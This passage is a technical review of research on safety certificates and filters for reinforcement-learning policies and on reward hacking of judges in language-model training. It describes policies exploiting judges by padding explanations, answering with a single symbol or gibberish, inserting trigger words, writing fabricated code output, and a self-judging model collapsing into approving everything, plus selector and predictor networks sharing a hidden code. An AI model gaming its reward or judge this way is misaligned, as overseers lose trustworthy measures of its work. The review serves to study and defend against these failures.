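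The bound applies only if B rises slowly enough under the actions the policy takes, but the theorem that Majumdar and colleagues use to check this requires only that some suitable action exist at each state. If a car is approaching a wall and braking would keep B low enough, the theorem's condition holds even if the policy accelerates, so the result shows at most that a safe choice was available. Recomputing B more often would not fix this second problem. The printed formula for c also takes the smallest value over all states, but a limit that holds everywhere needs the largest.

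The stated confidence level is also too high. The allowance for estimation error used in the experiments is supposed to have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being too small, but under the theorem's formula that chance is about 1 in 150. The cause appears to be a base-10 logarithm where the formula requires a natural one.

The data come from a store of past transitions, many recorded under earlier policies. These older transitions remain valid because the next state depends only on the current state and action. But the error bound assumes independent samples, and steps from the same trajectory are not independent. The stored data may also include few samples from states that only the newest policy visits.

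Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, avoid some of these problems by freezing the policy and counting how many of its trajectories break a safety rule. The rule can apply to a whole trajectory, such as a limit on average speed. They fit a certificate to N trajectories and set aside the k that break the rule. If the certificate has d adjustable parameters, an existing theorem limits the probability of violation to ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when

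C(k + d − 1, k) · Pr[Bin(N, ε) ≤ k + d − 1] ≤ δ

Here C is the number of ways to choose k items from k + d − 1, and Bin(N, ε) is the number of violations in N independent trials that each have probability ε. The terms that contain d correct for fitting the certificate to the same trajectories that later support it. With the paper's settings of N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, if 50 trajectories break the rule and the certificate has 11 parameters, the theorem gives a limit of about 13.5 per cent, well above the observed 5 per cent. Prashant and Easwaran calculate their published figures with a shorter formula that omits C. It would give 8.9 per cent in this example, so their figures may be too optimistic.

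The theorem does not account for a policy fitted to the trajectories during training, so a policy update requires new bounds. Prashant and Easwaran recompute them. They first train a policy, then construct a strict and a lenient certificate and continue training from starting states that tend to lead into the region between the two. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the probability of violation.

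| System | After initial training | After further ordinary training | After further targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
| Cart with pole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

For the ant, further ordinary training raised both bounds, so anyone still using the old ones would have been overconfident. The new bounds also assume that trajectories in deployment resemble the sampled ones. A robot that starts from different positions would need new sampled trajectories even if its policy had not changed.

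### Policies that depend on a filter

A filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest safe ones lets the policy change without a new certificate. But a policy that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They wrote the barrier by hand as the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter limits the robot's speed towards that obstacle or wall to a fixed multiple of the distance. If the multiple is 1 per second, for example, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than half a metre per second.

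Some policies also received a safety reward, which penalised proposals that broke this limit or that the filter had to change. Yang and colleagues measured how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
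| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained only behind a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one. This is because when the policy proposes driving into an obstacle during training, the filter diverts the robot, and the policy receives the reward for the diverted path. The collision never happens, so little discourages the proposal unless training includes the safety reward.

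Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid robot. They trained a policy for a real humanoid with the filter and the safety reward, then deployed it without either. The robot climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, but stumbled on them when using a policy trained without the barrier.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the filter in place instead. It proves that the policy and filter together can earn as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

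A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any policy combined with the filter also behaves like some safe policy. The best reward any policy can earn with the filter is therefore the same as the best reward a safe policy can earn without it. The results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the two policies trained behind the filter performed almost equally well when it was running.

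The theorem also requires the filter to stay the same over time. Joint training breaks this condition, because each change to the filter alters the results of the policy's actions. A learned filter is unlikely to be perfect either. A policy that relies on the filter may often propose dangerous actions, which gives the filter more chances to let one through. An engineer can measure this dependence by testing the policy alone in a simulator, even if the policy will always run with its filter once deployed.

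### Gaps in the filter's training data

When there is no formula for the barrier, engineers may instead train a safety critic, a network that estimates how close the system will come to failure if it takes a given action now and then acts as safely as it can. The filter uses this estimate to decide which actions to allow.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, point out that the critic usually learns from the actions of a cautious safety policy, but the filter has to evaluate the actions of a policy trying to complete a task. A policy that avoids grasping a bag produces hardly any data about what happens when the robot drags or lifts it.

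Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to handle an open bag of sweets, with camera images as its main input. Without a filter, an unsafe lifting motion always spilled the sweets. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the filter caused erratic movements, and the sweets spilled in 20 per cent of trials. They then trained a critic on equal numbers of trajectories from the safety policy and a policy designed to do the task, which reduced both the erratic movements and the spills.

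Labels can cause a related problem. A person can easily mark an image as "spilled" or "not spilled", but such labels do not show how close the robot is to a spill. A critic trained on them may rate nearly all actions as equally safe until just before failure. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty that makes the critic's score change gradually between safe and failed examples.

With both changes, a filtered policy trained on human demonstrations picked up the bag without spilling in 80 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 38 per cent for the same policy without a filter. No sweets spilled in any filtered trial, so the chance of a spill is below about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for the same mix of starting positions. This bound comes from testing, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their reliance on learned models rules out formal guarantees.

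The policy that supplied the task data stayed fixed while the critic learned. In joint training, the policy would keep changing, and the critic would need data on new actions as they appeared.

The experiment would also need to keep data from earlier policies, because a policy produces fewer examples of unsafe states as it becomes safer. If an early policy enters unsafe states on 5 per cent of steps and a later one on 0.01 per cent, 1,000 transitions from the early policy contain about 50 unsafe states, while 1,000 from the later one will usually contain none. A critic trained only on recent data could lose its ability to detect unsafe states just as the policy seemed to have become safe.

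*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping earlier unsafe and near-unsafe transitions in a large store while the policy changes. A backup policy, which seeks the least harmful action, also sometimes controls the robot so that the critic receives data on the backup policy's choices. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the filter stays fixed during each update of that policy. Fixing the filter restores the theorem's condition that the filter does not change, but only until the next filter update.

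Old transitions are useful because they record what the system did, and later updates don't change that record. A handwritten formula gives the harm at each state, so this part of the training target doesn't depend on the policy or the critic. The rest of the target is the critic's estimate for the next state, and errors in that estimate can spread to earlier states.

FAITH also covers situations in which no action is safe. The filter's training loss combines the size of its correction with the predicted harm, and training gradually gives more weight to the harm. When a humanoid robot was pushed too hard to keep its balance safely, the filter made it fall away from a protected region that represented a person. In a simulated 29-joint walking task, the robot was safe in 99.95 per cent of cases and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. Zhang and colleagues describe the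 critic's output as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate.

### Monitoring the barrier during operation

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* proposes that an engineer who cannot prove a barrier is valid keep testing it while the system runs. An ordinary statistical test is designed for checking the result once, after a planned number of observations. If the engineer repeats it after every step, it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing is wrong. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often the engineer checks.

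A standard way to build such a test is to bet against the barrier. Suppose the claim is that, whatever has happened so far, the next step violates the barrier's condition with a probability of at most 1 per cent. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 5 after a violation and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after a step without one. If the true probability is exactly 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

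0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The stake therefore does not grow on average while the claim is true. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, so this is also the maximum probability of a false alarm if the monitor raises the alarm at 20. If violations actually occur on 5 per cent of steps, the alarm typically comes after about 75 steps.

This limit on false alarms still holds after policy updates, because the claim is only about the next step, whatever the history. But detection may become slower. After 200 steps without a violation, the stake has fallen to about 0.0003, and even an unbroken run of violations would take seven steps to trigger the alarm. Restarting the stake at 1 after each policy update speeds up detection, but each restart can raise the overall chance of a false alarm by up to 5 percentage points.

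The monitor checks only the states that the system visits, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the barrier is valid elsewhere. An alarm can still come before any harm. When the barrier's condition limits how fast B may rise, a policy can violate that condition well inside the certified set, while a backup controller still has time to take over.

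## Language-model training against a judge that stays fixed

Unlike a barrier, a judge's score for a language model has no condition that an engineer can check at every step. The score can rise because the responses improve or because the policy finds the judge's errors, and Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers therefore also score the responses with a hidden reference, a more trusted measure that is never used to reward the policy. The experiments below keep the judge fixed and train only the policy, so they give a baseline for runs in which developers also retrain the judge.

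### Scoring every response twice

Researchers freeze a judge and train the policy to get higher scores from it. They also periodically score the policy's responses with the reference. Suppose the share of responses that the judge accepts rises from 50 to 90 per cent, while the share that the reference accepts rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the reference is right, only 10 points of the judge's 40-point increase reflect better responses.

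The comparison shows how large the gap is and when it appears during training. Because the judge is frozen, any lasting change in the average score it gives must come from the policy.

It is hard to find a reference to check the judge against. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and notes that true quality is unobservable in practice. If a reliable measure were easy to apply to every response, developers would train on it. Researchers therefore use a reference that is impractical to consult that often, or choose a task whose right answers a program can compute.

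### Proxy and gold reward models

Precise curves would take a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as the reference instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then optimised responses against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

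They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fit the curves:

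best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain is lost under the first formula, and at about 37 per cent of that distance under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

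Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing movement away from the initial policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

The fall in the gold score also suggests that the proxy's errors aren't just independent noise. Suppose they were, and that the gold score and the noise were both normally distributed and equally variable. Responses that scored two points higher on the proxy would then score one point higher on the gold score, on average. Noise like this makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must be causing the fall, such as errors that follow a pattern.

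Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They also flipped 25 per cent of the proxy's training labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Using the lowest score from five proxies as the reward prevented the fall in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning it only reduced the fall, but adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy prevented it. But the five proxies learned from the same data, so this method offers little protection against errors they share. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

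### A rubric judge and a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria for that question, and the policy's reward was the weighted share that the judge marked as met. The hidden reference was a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which applied the same criteria.

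Mahmoud and colleagues define the exploitation rate over windows of 25 training iterations. They take the criteria that the judge marks as met at the end of a window but not at the start, and compute the share, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39 per cent. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate.

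| Judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the medical rate rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The stronger judge gave wrong credit only about a seventh as many times, but its errors were of the same kinds. Both judges often gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one part, or for a statement that was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

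Part of the initial 39 per cent exploitation rate may be chance, because a borderline criterion can flip from unmet to met without the policy having learned anything. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. If wrong new credits stayed at 39 per window while correct ones fell from 61 to 21, the rate would rise to 65 per cent.

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, provides better evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weaker judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the results do not show how much such runs vary.

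They also found a warning sign that takes less computation. They let the policy answer with the rubric in view, then computed the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. There were only a handful of runs, so this pattern may not always hold.

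### A more accurate judge that failed later

A judge can also pass its tests and then fail during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied programs that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Almost every answer the programs accepted was right, but they rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers, often because of their format. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the rejected answers to a small language model for a second verdict, which raised the trained policy's average on several benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent.

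They then fine-tuned the small judge. On a fixed set of difficult answers, it now recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent. Of the answers it accepted, 73 per cent were correct, up from 68 per cent. During the policy's training, the judge's reward agreed well with the hidden reference, GPT-4o, for about 450 iterations. Then the reward surged, and the reference score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. The best version of the policy from this run averaged only 55.6 per cent.

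The fixed test had not revealed the weakness because it contained only genuine attempts at the problems. After the failure, Huang and colleagues tested many judges on nonsense answers. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often fooled, while one trained to give only a verdict accepted about 1 per cent or less of answers of the main types. When they trained a policy against that judge, the policy's reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the reference.

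The original small judge was puzzling, because it too accepted many nonsense answers, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance and the judge then accepts it. The expected number of rewards for a trick in each training step is

responses per step × how often the policy produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

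With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4 per cent of responses and that the judge accepts half the time is rewarded about five times per step. A trick that appears in 0.3 per cent of responses is rewarded less than once per step on average, even if the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time.

Lyu and colleagues taught a policy to produce 14 known tricks at different rates, then trained it against several judges while a hidden program checked the answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest product of production rate and acceptance rate by the judge. The trick with the highest acceptance rate alone came first in only 6. A judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned accepted "{" as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original judge. On hard problems,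 policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

The product also predicted when a trick would take hold. This happened after the trick had been rewarded roughly 230 to 800 times, so rarer tricks took longer. A long period of agreement between judge and reference may therefore mean only that the policy has not yet been rewarded for nonsense often enough to learn it.

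Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a reward counts for more when few of the others earn one. A trick that the judge accepted had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. But without the deliberate teaching, the policy almost never produced these tricks, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The experiment therefore helps predict which known trick a policy will find first, but it doesn't measure how often policies discover tricks unaided.

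### An exact score for every response

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided a fallible panel by choosing a task with a computable answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The policy must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true score rewards citing relevant features and penalises citing irrelevant ones.

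Each run trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against either the exact score or one of seven kinds of weakened judge. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results for one setting, they come from separate runs.

| Judge | What it rewards | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Relevant features and no others | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.667, 0.639 |
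| Recall only | Relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | The exact score, but misreads each feature with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 5%: 0.821; 15%: 0.678, 0.648; 30%: 0.641 |
| Coarse | The exact score, but confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | The exact score for rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
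| Language model | The exact score, but a language model decides which features the response cites | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only judges by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. Because it included all three relevant features, neither judge would penalize the other five. On rules held out from training, the sufficiency judge gave the padded explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667.

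The outcome-only judge failed differently. Nearly every response contained the right decision, so nearly all earned the same reward. Since training compares responses with each other, 137 of 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal.

Heavy noise did about as much damage as the exploited judges, but it was easier to notice. With 15 per cent noise, the first run ended with a judge score of 0.515 and a true score of 0.678. A developer going by the judge's scores would have worried more than necessary about that policy, and not enough about the padded one.

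The coarse, outdated and language-model judges did little or no harm because they still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure this before training by counting how often a judge preferred the worse of two explanations. The coarse judge did so in 3 per cent of comparisons, the sufficiency judge in 21 per cent and the outcome-only judge in 50 per cent, no better than chance. At the same error rate, judges that overrated explanations did about twice as much harm as judges that underrated them.

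In ten further runs with different software and models, the sufficiency judge always led to a lower true score than the exact one, though three of the differences were within the range of chance. The losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why.

### Errors that training can reproduce

Counting a judge's errors is therefore not enough to predict how much they will harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show this with arithmetic problems and judges whose errors they designed. One judge accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to put the word in front of mostly correct calculations, and progress stalled once nearly every response earned the full reward. Another judge accepted any response containing "python". The policy learned to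 write code that it could not run and to invent the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

In another experiment, the judge accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of these errors, so that the judge accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. Training with this more accurate judge gave worse results, probably because its errors now pushed the policy consistently in one direction. Random errors and rejections of correct answers mostly just delayed learning.

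*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found an even larger contrast between two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The policy was a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters, and the task was 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the judge accepted the right product and two wrong answers, one that was the same for all 64 problems and one that was not shared across them. The first repair made the judge reject the shared answer everywhere, and the second made it reject all the unshared ones. Each repair therefore removed one accepted wrong answer per problem, or 64 in total.

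At the learning rate a developer would probably have chosen, true accuracy was 98.7 per cent after the first repair and 90.9 per cent after the second. At three times that rate, the difference grew to 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The judge's score stayed above 97 per cent in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The difference arises because all the problems use the same network weights. If the judge accepts the answer 17 on every problem, each reward for 17 makes that answer more likely on the other problems too. If the judge accepts 17 on only one problem, its probability falls whenever the policy tries it on any of the other 63. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

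At the lower learning rate, however, sharing explained only about 2 of the 8 points, an estimate compatible with zero. The rest came from how often the initial policy gave each kind of wrong answer. Li and colleagues also planted the errors in the initial policy themselves and have not tested the effect on a full-sized language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, similarly concludes that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It describes the evidence as strong in a few settings and limited elsewhere.

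### When the reference is wrong too

If the judge and the reference disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may accept the same bad responses. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 1,000 answers and found almost complete agreement, but these were ordinary answers, not the output of a policy trained for hundreds of iterations to fool a judge.

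Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how a panel performs on answers of the second kind. Zhou trained a policy on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems and compared its answers with known solutions, which neither the policy nor the judge saw. After training, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, but only 20 per cent were right. A panel of three models from different families, including the original judge, then judged the wrong answers. All three accepted 55 per cent of them, up from 44 per cent before training, so a researcher who used this panel as the reference would have missed more than half of the errors.

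A reference can also share the judge's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same rubric as the judge, so it could not detect anything the rubric left out. They therefore had the panel's three models compare the policy's medical answers from before and after it was trained against the stronger judge, both with and without the rubric. The models preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78 per cent without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised mistakes or padding.

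In Zhou's experiments, requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before it used the policy's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 per cent to 1 per cent. Using more judges or a larger one did not solve the problem. Committing first works only for questions that the judge can answer itself.

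## Experiments in which judge and policy are trained towards the same goal

When training updates both the judge and the policy, a rise in the judge's average score can come from a change in either model. If both are trained on the same reward, nothing in the training makes one correct the other. In theory, such a pair earns the most reward when the judge approves everything. Some experiments have come close to that outcome, while others have failed in ways that are harder to notice.

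### Two networks that share a code

The mechanism is easiest to see in cooperative rationalization, the game described earlier between a selector of text and a predictor that sees only the selection. The two can settle on a poor selection, but *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse outcome. A selector that picks individual words and can tell from the full text whether a review is positive could pick the last word of every positive review and the first word of every negative one. The predictor would then always be right just by noticing which end of the review the word came from, even though the word itself would explain nothing.

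Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code in the sentences of beer reviews that describe appearance. The selector, which was penalised for picking more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces, tended to pick colour words. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive review and others a negative one. From a review that praised the beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked only the words for dark brown and black. The code also worked poorly on reviews outside the training set, where the predictor was right 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the whole text.

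The predictor learned from true sentiment labels throughout, so outside labels alone did not prevent the code. The labels recorded whether a review was positive, but not whether the selected words were the reason.

Training another classifier on the words the selector left out can detect a code. If the selected words contain the real evidence, the rest should be hard to classify. Yu and colleagues ran this test on a balanced set of reviews, where the selector picked about eight words from each. They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then picks words to match its prediction.

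| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, with opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicted the label first was mostly passing on its own prediction, and it left the evidence in the unselected text. The words it left out were more informative than those left out by a random selection. It seemed almost perfect because its accuracy was close to the 87.1 per cent reached by a classifier that read the full text.

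The opponent in the table is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, while training rewards the selector for making it fail. Adding the opponent lowered the last selector's accuracy by 1.7 points but made the remaining words much less informative. Two human evaluators who saw only those words said they couldn't tell the sentiment in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 43.5 per cent for the ordinary selector. A classifier could still predict the label from the remaining words far more often than chance, so the selection was incomplete.

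### A verifier that faces an opponent

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set the two main players, a prover and a verifier, against each other. The prover sends a message, which the verifier uses to answer a yes-or-no question. Training always rewards the verifier for the right answer. In cooperative training, the prover has the same goal. In the prover-verifier game, the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says "yes", whether or not that is right.

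In the simplest task, the verifier sees only a token from the prover and must decide whether a hidden bit is 1. The prover can send token 1 only when the bit is 1 and token 0 only when the bit is 0, so token 1 proves that the bit is 1. It can send any other token at any time. A cooperative pair might instead settle on token 7 for a 1 and token 9 for a 0, which works perfectly as long as the prover keeps to the code. In the game, the prover would also send token 7 when the bit is 0, so the verifier would learn to trust only token 1.

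The verifier's accuracy during training does not show which kind of rule it has learned, so Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further to get a "yes", and they used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. They ran the same test on a task with small images, in which the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign but could see only part of the image, with the prover's message indicating where to look.

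Both kinds of verifier accepted every true claim. The cooperatively trained verifier also accepted every false one, in both tasks and under both attacks. The verifier trained in the game rejected all false claims, except for about 1 per cent when the optimiser searched for messages in the image task. Anil and colleagues call these rejection rates precision in their tables and specificity elsewhere. They must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero.

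The attacks could have missed hard-to-find false proofs, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, and both tasks are tiny. But the comparison isolates the effect of the prover's goal. A cooperative prover never sends misleading messages during training, so the verifier has no examples that would teach it to reject them.

Giving the prover and verifier opposed goals does not guarantee informative messages, because the outcome also depends on which player commits first. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the prover commits to a way of writing messages before the verifier fits its best response. The prover's loss is −ln(P), where P is the probability that the verifier outputs "yes". If the messages carry no information, P is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If they let the verifier give the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11 on true claims and 2.30 on false ones,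 or 1.20 on average. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages.

If the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule that works even against the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the protocols in which the prover can convince the verifier of every true claim and no false one. When both players choose at once, these protocols are still equilibria, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores every message. The experiments used alternating updates, which approximate simultaneous play. In the token task, the verifier got five updates for each prover update.

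Later work applied the game to language models, but this lowered their accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, in a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, a prover trained this way solved about 60 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee suggest that accuracy falls because one model has to learn both to find the answer and to present it in a form the verifier can check.

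One experiment splits the prover into a solver and a translator. It first trains the solver on correct answers and freezes it. The translator then learns to rewrite the solver's work so that the verifier is more likely to accept it, with a penalty for changing the answer. In an opposing role, the translator argues for wrong answers. The verifier learns to tell right from wrong using the true answers.

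The frozen solver was right on 57.0 per cent of test problems, the solver and translator together on 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained in the ordinary game on 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which could explain part of its low score. In the second round of training, the opposing translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

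The main change for joint training is that the verifier no longer affects which answer the system gives. The translator and verifier can still adapt to each other's style, but the system's answers stay the same even if the verifier starts to rate a bad argument highly.

### One model in both roles

A language model can judge its own responses, which removes the need for a separate judge model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit or a banned keyword. Another model turned each instruction into a checklist. The policy wrote a response and then answered "yes" or "no" for each item, and its reward depended on how many items it had marked as met. The hidden reference was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

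Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues describe this as consistent with what they call always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves almost every item regardless of the response. They give two reasons why such a collapse is likely when one model has both roles:

- The policy and judge share their blind spots. The responses that come most easily to the model are also the ones it is most likely to overrate.
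- They share their weights. A policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by producing responses that the judge already rates highly. With shared weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

Another run helps to separate these reasons. Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, so the judge started with the same blind spots as the policy but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps the policy scored 73.8 per cent, almost the same as at the start. With a stronger outside model as the judge, the policy reached 84.0 per cent in the same number of steps. The shared blind spots may therefore explain why self-judging brought no improvement, while the shared weights may explain the decline. This evidence is only suggestive, because the run with a frozen judge was half as long as the one that collapsed.

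The remedy adds three things to the training. The model practises judging examples with known labels. It also practises judging its own recent responses, using the verdicts on which repeated judgments mostly agreed. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item. With labelled examples and a mild penalty, the policy scored 75.6 per cent after 100 steps. Adding recent responses raised the score to 76.3 per cent, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0 per cent.

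This is a modest gain over the starting score, and 100 steps is a short test, since Dash and colleagues had demonstrated the failure over 400 steps. The judge also labels the recent responses, so only the examples with known labels add outside information. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes access to such examples.

### Answers that became more convincing

Approval can also rise without the judge becoming more lenient. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers, and training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Approval rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

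To find the cause, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones. Since the judge was frozen, most of the rise must have come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and well structured, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy for matching the true answers, the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

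Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after the training, although they had played no part in it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge's family, 8 billion parameters | 59% | 83% |
| Original judge's family, 14 billion parameters | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 76% | 92% |

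Zhou's explanation is that none of these judges has the right answer, so each estimates how plausible the given answer looks. If they rely on similar cues, training that makes answers look more plausible to one judge will also do so for the others. In support of this, a panel of three judges from different families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, while about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. The much smaller rise for Llama suggests that the judges share only some of their cues.

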